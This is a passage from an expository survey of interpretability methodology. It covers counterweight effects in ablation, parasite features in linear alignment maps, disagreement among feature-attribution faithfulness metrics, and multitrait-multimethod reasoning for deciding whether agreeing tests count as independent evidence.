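Keeping altered activations close to natural ones is a partial remedy. The paper trains an alignment map with an added penalty for the distance between each altered state and the average natural state with the same variable values. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, maps trained only to keep states close also worked better on classes not seen in training. A smaller distance makes hidden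 pathways less likely to interfere but doesn't guarantee that they stay inactive.

### Self-repair that was already under way

Ablation can also mislead when other components respond to it. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads for IOI are one example. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which push against the main component during normal use rather than acting only when it fails. When an ablation weakens the main component, the counterweights push back less, so the output falls by less than expected.

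To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a component's signal instead of simply deleting it. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Let a be a neuron's normal value on one statement and m the midpoint between its values on the two. If an intervention sets the neuron to v, its dose amounts to

dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

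A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false by setting the neuron to the midpoint of its two values, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement. In the invented example below, the neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3.

| Intervention | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
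|---|---|---|---|
| Use the midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap in the other statement's value | 2 or 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Here, zero ablation reverses the signal at triple strength on the true statement and triples it on the false one, instead of removing the neuron's information as intended. Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal, but leaves half of it in one case and reverses it at half strength in the other. Neither method lets the researcher control how much the signal changes, and the amount varies from one pair of statements to the next.

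Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the answer at each dose. Within the range from −1 to 1, they found that

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

was a good approximation. A counterweight has a negative slope. If its baseline is 0.5 and its slope −1.5, it contributes −1 in normal use, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the first and last of these would see a component that opposed the answer turn into one that supports it, and might conclude that it had stepped in as a backup.

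Of the 81 directions tested (single neurons or combinations of them), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which pass on the main component's signal. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, typically to within 9% of the full range. The contribution of a backup that switches on only once the main signal is weak enough should stay flat and then rise. The results at these five doses make such a sudden switch unlikely for most of these directions, though they can't rule out every other smooth curve.

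The model's weights support the idea that the slopes are permanent. Directions whose input weights were better aligned with the main component's output tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This alignment predicts how steep a slope is, but not whether it is positive or negative.

In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests that at least part of the known backup behaviour exists before any ablation, but the other three heads did not follow the rule, so other explanations remain possible. Most of the evidence also comes from a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

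The damage from an ablation may combine the component's own effect, the response of other components that normally counteract it, and the size of the perturbation, which isn't controlled. Two studies that ablate the same head in different ways could then give different estimates of its importance, even if both measure the damage accurately.

### The subspace illusion and the reply to it

Interventions on directions, such as those found by DAS, can go wrong in another way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. The illusion requires two directions in the network's activations: one whose value differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but is dormant, meaning its value is the same for every input.

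For example, suppose the first of two units is −1 for "John" and 1 for "Mary", but has no connection to the output. The second unit is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but if it were positive, the network would output "Mary". Swapping either unit alone between the two inputs doesn't change the output. Now suppose we swap only the component along the diagonal between the two units, from the state for "Mary", (1, 0), into the state for "John", (−1, 0). This adds 1 to both units, giving (0, 1). The second unit is now positive, so the network outputs "Mary". This result suggests that the diagonal stores the name, but the swap has turned a difference that doesn't affect the output into a signal that no ordinary input produces.

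Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on a part of the activations that doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that this alone doesn't make an intervention unfaithful, because a real representation may overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Suppose an earlier layer writes the name into both units, giving (−1, −1) for "John" and (1, 1) for "Mary", and the output depends only on the second unit. The earlier layer then represents the name along the diagonal, even though the first unit doesn't affect the output.

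The reply means that researchers can't reject a direction just because part of it is inactive. They need another way to distinguish a real variable from two directions that an alignment map has joined.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that the problem can occur without an inactive direction. They imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone claims that the choice depends on gender, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A linear alignment map can make the model appear to work this way, even though no competent model of English does.

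Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n determine the verb, which is plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. We describe the state by two new coordinates, g and n − 1.5g, and falsely claim that the first controls the verb. For "man", the coordinates are −1 and 0.5. If we change the first to 1, its value for "woman", and keep the second at 0.5, n becomes 2. The model now writes "are", as the false claim predicts. Sutter and colleagues call a variable like this a parasite feature because it uses one direction to tell inputs apart and an unrelated one to steer the output.

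They prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever

gap / spread > (largest value + threshold) / (2 × separation).

The right-hand side is the amplification needed to push even the most distant state across the boundary between two outputs. Less amplification is needed when the two groups of inputs, such as "man" and "woman", are further apart. The spread is the variation within a group, and the gap is the smallest distance between a state and the steering threshold. The inequality ensures that the amplification is strong enough to change the output when the inputs belong to different groups but too weak when they belong to the same one. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out the lookup tables behind the theorem on unrestricted maps, but not this trick.

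In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues found a map that let the subject's gender control the verb's number. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. A check without swaps would show that gender doesn't determine the verb's number, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman".

The other main case is harder to dismiss because the claim is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so using a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

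Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to think that this variable is a parasite. When they moved activations around the plane the map had found, problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. By contrast, for a real variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. They could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would require. Removing the plane lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% for random planes.

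Checking for unnatural activations may not expose a parasite, because the steering direction can be active in ordinary use, as it is for plural subjects. The altered state may then be one that the network often reaches from other inputs. Researchers also have to judge whether the two directions are unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues define this only informally. The judgment is clear for gender and number, which are separate grammatical features. For the carry, the argument relies partly on an ablation, and Sutter and colleagues note that other components might have compensated for it.

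## Correlations between metrics across many explanations

Circuits and alignment maps take a lot of work to find, which limits how many of them researchers can compare. Feature attribution is a simpler kind of explanation that software can produce in bulk. It gives each feature of an input, such as a word in a review or a patch of an image, a value for how much it affected the model's output. Researchers can score thousands of these explanations with several metrics and calculate how much the metrics agree.

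### What the metrics do to the input

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give formulas for three common metrics. Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer on input x, such as the probability of the class it chose, and let R be the features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

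sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score falls when R is deleted. The score should fall if R matters, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only R remains, so a lower value is better.

Infidelity tests the importance values themselves. The researcher changes the input and uses the values of the changed features to predict how far the score should fall. Then

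infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)².

A lower value is better. The changes can be deletions or random noise.

Suppose a film review contains the words "awful", "boring" and "long". A model calculates its score for "negative" by adding 0.6 if the review contains "awful", "boring" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "long", so this review scores 0.9. One explanation gives the three words importance values of 0.6, 0 and 0.3, and another gives them 0, 0 and 0.3. If R contains only the top word, that word is "awful" for the first explanation and "long" for the second.

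| Metric | First explanation | Second explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.3 | Second |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.6 | First |
| Infidelity, deleting one random word (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0 | Second |
| Infidelity, deleting all three words (lower is better) | 0 | 0.36 | First |

Deleting "awful" changes nothing while "boring" remains, but "awful" alone preserves most of the score. Necessity and sufficiency differ here, as they do for circuits. Either explanation can score better on infidelity, depending on which changes the researcher makes. According to Shanklin and colleagues, any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as happens here.

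These metrics are causal in that the researcher changes the input and observes the effect on the output. But they use only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so two networks that give the same score for every input get the same results, even if they run different algorithms. The metrics can therefore support a claim about which inputs a model responds to, but not about how it processes them.

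### Rank correlation

Metrics have different units, so researchers usually compare the orders in which they place explanations. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if one metric ranks four methods 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

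Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In this example, five of the six pairs match, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low infidelity, so if the two metrics agreed completely, the correlation between their raw values would be −1. Researchers have to reverse the sign of one metric before a positive correlation means agreement.

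### Disagreement between methods and between metrics

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied disagreement between explanation methods. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom (84%) had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. Most interviewees cared whether the explanations named the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. All but one thought the importance values were not comparable between methods.

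LIME and SHAP values differ partly because the methods calculate different things. LIME fits a linear model to a network's outputs on variations of an input, and its values are that model's coefficients. SHAP divides the prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' answers into measures of agreement. One is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, which is 60% if they share three of their top five. By these measures, the six methods they tested on four datasets often disagreed. They also asked 24 data scientists how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

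Neely and colleagues had already found such disagreement in 2021. Krishna and colleagues report that the study used Kendall's τ to compare LIME, attention weights and several other methods. If researchers judge a new method by how closely it matches an established one, this disagreement makes the verdict depend on which established method they choose. A match also doesn't show that either method is right.

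Disagreement between metrics is separate from disagreement between explanations. In the film review example, the two explanations disagree about "awful", and the metrics disagree about which explanation is better. But two methods could also give different explanations that every metric ranks in the same order.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined the metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), where saliency means a feature's importance. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the paper applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the correlations as weak and says that the top method under one metric was often at the bottom under another. It adds that some metrics depended strongly on settings in ways their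 inventors had not documented.

### A cluster of metrics that share a deletion step

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement. It applied 17 metrics to explanations from 13 attribution methods, using four models and eight datasets of documents such as letters, forms and receipts. The table shows how closely nine of the faithfulness metrics agreed in their rankings of the methods.

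| Metric | What the researcher does | Better value | Correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area over the deletion curve | Deletes the most important features first and averages the fall in score | Higher | Strong within the cluster |
| Area between deletion curves | Compares deleting the most important features first with deleting the least important first | Higher | Strong within the cluster |
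| Sufficiency | Adds features to an empty document, most important first | Lower | Strong within the cluster |
| Faithfulness estimation | Deletes features separately and correlates the falls with their importance values | Higher | Strong within the cluster |
| Faithfulness correlation | Deletes random groups and correlates the falls with the groups' total importance | Higher | Strong within the cluster |
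| Sensitivity-N | Deletes random groups and squares the errors in the predicted falls | Lower | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Deletes features separately and compares the ranks of importance and effect | Higher | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity | Adds random noise and squares the errors in the predicted falls | Lower | None |
| Monotonicity | Adds features, least important first, and checks that the score never falls | Higher | None |

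Saifullah and colleagues say that agreement between metrics can increase confidence in their results. But the five metrics in the cluster are far from independent, which weakens the case for convergent validity. They all replace features with the same neutral values. Some also use the same altered documents, because adding features from the top of the ranking reverses the series produced by deleting them from the bottom. The area between the deletion curves is therefore close to a combination of the first and third metrics in the table.

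Metrics that share a deletion step can share its faults. Suppose a document classifier treats any masked word in the heading as an empty field on a form. Masking a heading word then lowers the score for "letter", whatever the word was. An explanation that gives heading words high importance would tend to score well on all five metrics, and their agreement would not expose the mistake. Saifullah and colleagues tried to limit such effects by choosing the replacement values that reduced the models' performance least. They reasoned that a larger drop was more likely to come from unfamiliar inputs than from lost information.

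The shared step may also favour some attribution methods. Feature ablation measures a feature's importance by replacing it and recording the change in the output. Faithfulness estimation compares these importance values with the effects of the same replacements, so feature ablation should do well almost by definition. It did, as did occlusion, which replaces neighbouring features together and ranked as the most faithful method overall.

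Monotonicity and infidelity don't correlate with the other metrics, but this doesn't necessarily mean they measure something different. Monotonicity was 0 for most explanations, and infidelity was nearly the same for every method except the two based on attention, so neither could produce a meaningful ranking.

Sensitivity-N uses the same formula as infidelity but deletes features instead of adding noise, and it did correlate with the cluster. This suggests how researchers alter the input matters more than the formula. However, the comparison isn't exact, because Saifullah and colleagues calculated infidelity without first grouping features into whole words and image patches.

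Two metrics can correlate strongly and still rank different methods first. If they rank 13 methods identically except that the top four are in reverse order, ρ is still 0.945. Methods that score well can also give conflicting explanations. Occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients (which adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one) were among the top four for faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues applied all three to LayoutLMv3, a model that uses both the text and the image of a document. On one dataset, image patches made up 59% of the most important features according to occlusion, 83% according to attention and 18% according to integrated gradients.

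### Pooled and within-group correlations

The same data can support different conclusions about whether two metrics agree. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a metric for how well a model's predictions can be rebuilt from an explanation alone. They turn each explanation into curves showing how each feature's value raises or lowers the prediction, then measure how well the sum of the curves matches the model on new data. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the sum does no better than always predicting the average, and negative if it does worse.

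Selbæk and Hammer compared R² with five other metrics on 13 datasets, using four types of model and 20 splits of each dataset. This gave 1,040 groups, each with explanations from the same four methods. A pooled correlation ranks the explanations from all the groups together, while a within-group correlation ranks only the four methods in one group. They averaged the within-group correlations over all the groups.

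| Metric | What it measures | Better value | Pooled correlation with R² | Average within-group correlation with R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Errors in the predicted effects of noise | Lower | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between importance and the effects of deletion | Higher | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Max-sensitivity | Change in the explanation when the input changes slightly | Lower | −0.237 | 0.035 |
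| Complexity | Spread of importance over many features | Lower | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Sparseness | Concentration of importance in few features | Higher | 0.190 | 0.012 |

Pooling mixes two questions: whether the metrics agree on which method best explains a given model, and whether they agree on which models and datasets are easy to explain. These questions can have opposite answers, as in this invented example with three metrics, where higher is better for each.

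| Dataset | Method | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| First | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Within each dataset, A and B rank the methods identically, so ρ is 1. If we pool the six rows, ρ is −0.54, because A's scores are higher on the second dataset and B's scores are higher on the first. For A and C, ρ is −1 within each dataset but 0.54 when pooled. Someone choosing a method for a particular model needs the within-dataset correlation.

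In the real data, the pooled correlation between R² and max-sensitivity has a tiny p-value, but the within-group correlation is close to zero. The pooled correlation therefore seems to reflect differences between datasets and models, and is little help in choosing a method. For infidelity, the within-group correlation is stronger than the pooled one. This may be because infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, so its typical size can differ greatly between a model that predicts a probability and one that predicts wind speed.

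Selbæk and Hammer interpret the 0.433 for infidelity as agreement, but whether it is remains unclear because they don't say whether they reversed the metrics for which lower is better. Complexity and sparseness measure opposite properties, and their pooled correlations have opposite signs, which suggests that Selbæk and Hammer did not reverse complexity. If they did not reverse infidelity either, explanations with better R² tended to have worse infidelity.

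The within-group averages can also hide a lot of variation. An average of 0.45 could come from perfect agreement in 72.5% of the groups and complete reversal in the rest. The 1,040 groups are not independent either, because each dataset contributes 80 of them.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics on pairs of explanations where they knew which one was better. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then counted how often each metric rated the intact version higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

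| Metric | Correct on average | Correct for shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| R² | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Max-sensitivity was almost unrelated to R² within groups, yet it detected damage nearly as often as R² did. A low correlation doesn't show that either metric is useless, since both can expose bad explanations while ranking reasonable ones differently. The test may favour R², because the researchers damaged the same curves they use to calculate it. But this can't explain why infidelity usually rated a shuffled explanation above the intact one.

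### Correlations with human ratings

Some researchers compare metrics with human judgments instead. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. For example, a model that classified a mushroom as poisonous might have classified it as edible if the mushroom had no smell. The study had 167 participants and 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants rated the explanations on five qualities, including plausibility and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged these scores into an overall rating.

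Of seven automatic metrics, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the overall rating, at 0.307. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The trust score is higher when the altered input lies closer to known examples of its new class than to examples of other classes. Its correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings, but is unlikely to be due to chance, because the p-value of 0.004 stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by seven to allow for the number of metrics tested.

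The direction of the relationship is less certain. Participants used a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. They treat higher ratings as better, but on the original scale, the positive correlation would mean that people liked explanations with higher trust scores less. The average understandability rating of 1.87 would mean that participants generally found the explanations understandable if the scale was not reversed, and the opposite if it was.

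Pooling the datasets hid differences between them here too. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with the overall rating for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Across all 85 explanations, it had almost no correlation with the rating. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. But each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger.

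Using several metrics together did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in several kinds of predictive model. For each kind of model they report, the average result was worse than always predicting the mean rating. The best predictions of satisfaction with the heart disease explanations used three or four metrics, and adding more made the predictions worse.

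Participants judged whether an explanation seemed plausible and satisfying, not whether it matched what the model did, so these results don't show that the metrics are wrong about the model. If a model classifies mushrooms by an irrelevant detail, participants may well rate a faithful explanation of its answer poorly.

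## What agreement and disagreement between metrics show

Two metrics can agree because both measure how well an explanation fits a network, or because both respond to the same irrelevant detail. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of personality and intelligence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes telling the two cases apart by varying both what researchers measure and how.

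### Measuring the same thing in different ways

A psychological test combines a trait, such as honesty, with a method, such as a questionnaire, and both affect the score. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with 1934 data on schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seemed to depend more on the method than on the trait.

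Noise explains part of the gap. The word-association test of courtesy had a reliability of 0.28, meaning that two uses of the test should correlate at about 0.28. Two measures should not correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.48. The observed correlation of 0.13 is still far below that limit. The limit also applies to metrics for neural networks, so a low correlation may mean only that one of the metrics is noisy.

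Convergent validity requires measures of the same trait to correlate even when they use different methods. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be stronger than the correlations between measures of different traits, ideally even when those measures share a method.

For an invented example with circuits, suppose a researcher scores 50 circuits for sufficiency and necessity, using both zero ablation and resample ablation.

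| Scores compared | Same property? | Same ablation? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (zero) and sufficiency (resample) | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency (zero) and necessity (zero) | No | Yes | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency (zero) and necessity (resample) | No | No | 0.2 |

The 0.8 alone may be weak evidence that both metrics are good, because the other rows suggest that both scores mainly reflect how the network reacts to zeros.

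The distinction between trait and method isn't always clear. Campbell and Fiske note that one researcher's unwanted method effect may be the trait another wants to measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the problems that have limited use of later statistical versions of the framework. Circuit tests have this problem because the replacement value is part of the method but also determines which task the circuit has to perform.

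In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared how they ranked 53 models. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure bias, but its ranking was closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. The study did not cover explanation metrics, but these can also share design features.

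### How much a second pass adds

Suppose 100 of 200 proposed explanations are right, and a metric passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 90 right and 20 wrong explanations pass, so an explanation that passes has an 82% chance (90/110) of being right.

If a second metric has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it passes 81 of the 90 right explanations and 4 of the 20 wrong ones that the first metric passed. The chance that an explanation passing both metrics is right then rises to 81/85, or 95%. But if the second metric passes 80% of those wrong explanations, 16 remain, and the chance is only 81/97, or 84%.

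| Result | Chance that the explanation is right if errors are independent | Chance if errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First metric passes it | 82% | 82% |
| Both metrics pass it | 95% | 84% |
| First metric passes it, second fails it | 36% | 69% |

Disagreement is also less informative when the metrics' errors overlap. The second metric then fails only 4 of the 20 wrong explanations, along with 9 of the 90 right ones, so 9 of the 13 explanations it fails are right.

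The result also depends on what fraction of proposed explanations are right to begin with. If only one in ten is right, an explanation has a 33% chance of being right after one pass and a 69% chance after two independent passes. This matters for automatic searches, which may consider a huge number of candidates before one passes.

Researchers can estimate pass rates in networks whose mechanism they know, such as compiled transformers. They can run both metrics on correct explanations and deliberately wrong ones, then count how often both pass the same wrong explanation. With the pass rates above, both metrics should pass about 4% of wrong explanations if their errors are independent, and 16% if the errors overlap as in the example. But these rates may not carry over to networks trained in the usual way, where the metrics may make different errors.

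### Shared reasons for failure

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, uses the term robustness analysis for the search for results that hold across independent methods. The analysis has four steps:

- examine several independent ways of reaching or measuring a result;
- look for what stays the same across them;
- find out how far this agreement extends and what it depends on;
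- explain any cases where it breaks down.

Wimsatt also gives a mathematical reason for using independent methods. A chain of reasoning is sound only if every step is, so longer chains are more likely to fail. With several independent chains to the same conclusion, only one needs to be sound. For example, suppose a metric's result depends on three assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true: the replacement values do no harm, the inputs are representative, and the alignment map is not too flexible. The chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or 73%. If a second metric depends on three other assumptions, the chance that all the assumptions behind at least one result are true is 93%. If the two metrics share one assumption, that chance falls to 87%.

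Researchers can easily overestimate how independent several methods are. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms. Almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that it could overwhelm selection among individuals. Wade traced the conflict to five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection, so their different opinions had not made their models independent.

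Metrics can also fail together because they use the same data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates from English into Spanish and has to mark a doctor as male or female. In the toy training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, it could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Any number of metrics might support the "doctor" explanation on this data, and it could still be wrong. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would distinguish the two explanations.

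Before treating agreement between two tests as evidence, researchers can ask which wrong explanations would pass both. The tests discussed in earlier sections share several weaknesses.

| Pair of tests | A fault that both could miss | A fault that the second could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness under mean ablation and under resample ablation | A wrong description of what a head does | Reliance on information that the average preserves |
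| Average logit difference and causal scrubbing | Errors that cancel in an average | A wrong description of what a head does |
| IIA and causal scrubbing | Invented steps that don't affect the output | A claim about one particular connection |
| IIA and the local test | A map flexible enough to fit a wrong algorithm | Invented steps that don't affect the output |

A test that uses no ablation can add more evidence than another version of the same ablation. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes.

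### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Campbell and Fiske suggest that when two measures of a trait don't correlate, neither method may be adequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. They add that the lack of correlation may lead researchers to improve the concept rather than reject a test.

For explanations of neural networks, there are at least five possible causes. Each predicts a different pattern, so researchers can test for them.

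| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Scores lie close to the pass mark, and verdicts change from sample to sample | Repeat both tests on new inputs, with enough runs to separate the scores from the pass mark |
| Different questions | The verdicts are stable, and the gap appears when one particular setting changes | Turn one test into the other by changing one setting at a time |
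| Distortion by the intervention | Scores fall as activations become less natural, even if the replacements preserve the relevant information | Compare replacements that are equally unnatural but preserve different information |
| Several valid explanations | A rival explanation also passes, and combining the two may satisfy both tests | Score the rival and the combination, then look for an intervention on which their predictions differ |
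| A faulty metric | The metric fails right explanations or passes wrong ones where the answer is known | Apply it to a network with a known mechanism and to random networks |

Sampling error and faulty metrics are worth checking for first, because either could make the other checks misleading. Confidence intervals such as Asiaee's help with sampling error.

Metrics may disagree for more than one reason at once. For example, in the earlier network with two identical circuits, each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. Tests of sufficiency and necessity measure different properties, but they disagree here only because the network has two mechanisms. The two circuits together pass both tests.

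### A circuit that passes mean ablation and fails causal scrubbing

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit for IOI in a language model and claims that head D affects the output only by passing on whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name, "John", is the second.

The circuit recovers 92% of the logit difference under mean ablation, which is above the pass mark of 80%, but only 55% under causal scrubbing, which is below it. The researcher scored both tests by logit difference, so the disagreement can't come from using different output metrics.

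The researcher first repeats the tests on 1,000 new sentences and gets 91% and 56%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so sampling error is an unlikely cause. Next, the researcher applies causal scrubbing to a compiled transformer with a known algorithm. The correct explanation scores 99%, and a version with a false description of one head scores 40%. Because the false explanation scores much lower in this known case, a programming error is less likely.

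The next step is to turn mean ablation into causal scrubbing gradually.

| Test | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Mean-ablate everything outside the circuit | 92% |
| Resample everything outside the circuit instead | 89% |
| Also take D's activation from a sentence with the same repeated name in the same place | 87% |
| Take D's activation from any sentence with the repeated name in the same place | 55% |

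Most of the fall occurs in the last row, where the repeated name can change. Under the explanation, this replacement is allowed because D passes on only the name's position. The result suggests that D also passes on the name itself.

Distortion could produce the same fall if changing the name makes the combination of activations less natural. To check this, the researcher measures how far each altered state is from the ordinary ones and compares replacements at equal distances. Replacements recover 86% when they keep the name and 56% when they change it. Distance alone therefore can't explain the fall, although even a small change might activate a normally dormant pathway.

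The researcher also finds a rival circuit that uses another head, E, in place of D. It recovers 90% under mean ablation but scores 57% under causal scrubbing when the claim about D is applied to E. A circuit with both heads scores 58% under causal scrubbing. More than one circuit is sufficient, but this doesn't explain why the two tests disagree.

The remaining cause is that the tests check different claims. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit's heads suffice, and they do. Causal scrubbing also tests the description of D, and that description is incomplete. The researcher can keep the circuit and change the description to say that D passes on both the repeated name and its place.

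The score of 87% only weakly supports the new description, because the same experiment suggested that description. A new prediction would be a better test. If later heads use D's signal to avoid the repeated name, replacing D's activation with one from a sentence that repeats "Mary" should lower the score for "Mary" in the original sentence more than using one from a sentence that repeats "Tom" in the same place. The old description predicts no difference between the two replacements.

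If the score had already dropped to 55% in the third row, a change of name could not have been the cause. The researcher would then need to consider more seriously whether distortion caused the drop, or whether D passes on something else about the sentence. Restoring some of the normal signals could help distinguish these explanations, but only with matched random controls, which Geng and colleagues lacked.

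### Whether there is one true explanation

A single correct explanation would make it easier to tell which metric is wrong. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that one exists in explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining AI systems. On this view, the correct explanation is the causal model of whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the data, the AI model or a decision, and methods disagree because that model is hard to find.

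Karimi lists six questions, including how a model transforms its inputs and why a decision would have been different for another input. One theorem states that, under standard assumptions, the true causal model is enough to answer all six correctly. A second states that any other causal model must get at least one of them wrong. The second theorem follows largely from the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one question.

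The theorems are about the process that generated the data, which researchers rarely know completely. Karimi calls the theorems a normative ideal and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers try to approximate without knowing it. The theorems at least give researchers a definition of progress. A metric could then be judged by how well it measures the distance between an explanation and the true model.

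In one sense, researchers already have the true causal model of a trained neural network, because they know every weight. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability as successful and exact causal discovery at this level, but notes that nobody can understand billions of small parts. Researchers have to group the parts into larger variables, and Karimi accepts that no single grouping is correct for every purpose. Knowing the true low-level model therefore doesn't settle which simplified explanation is best.

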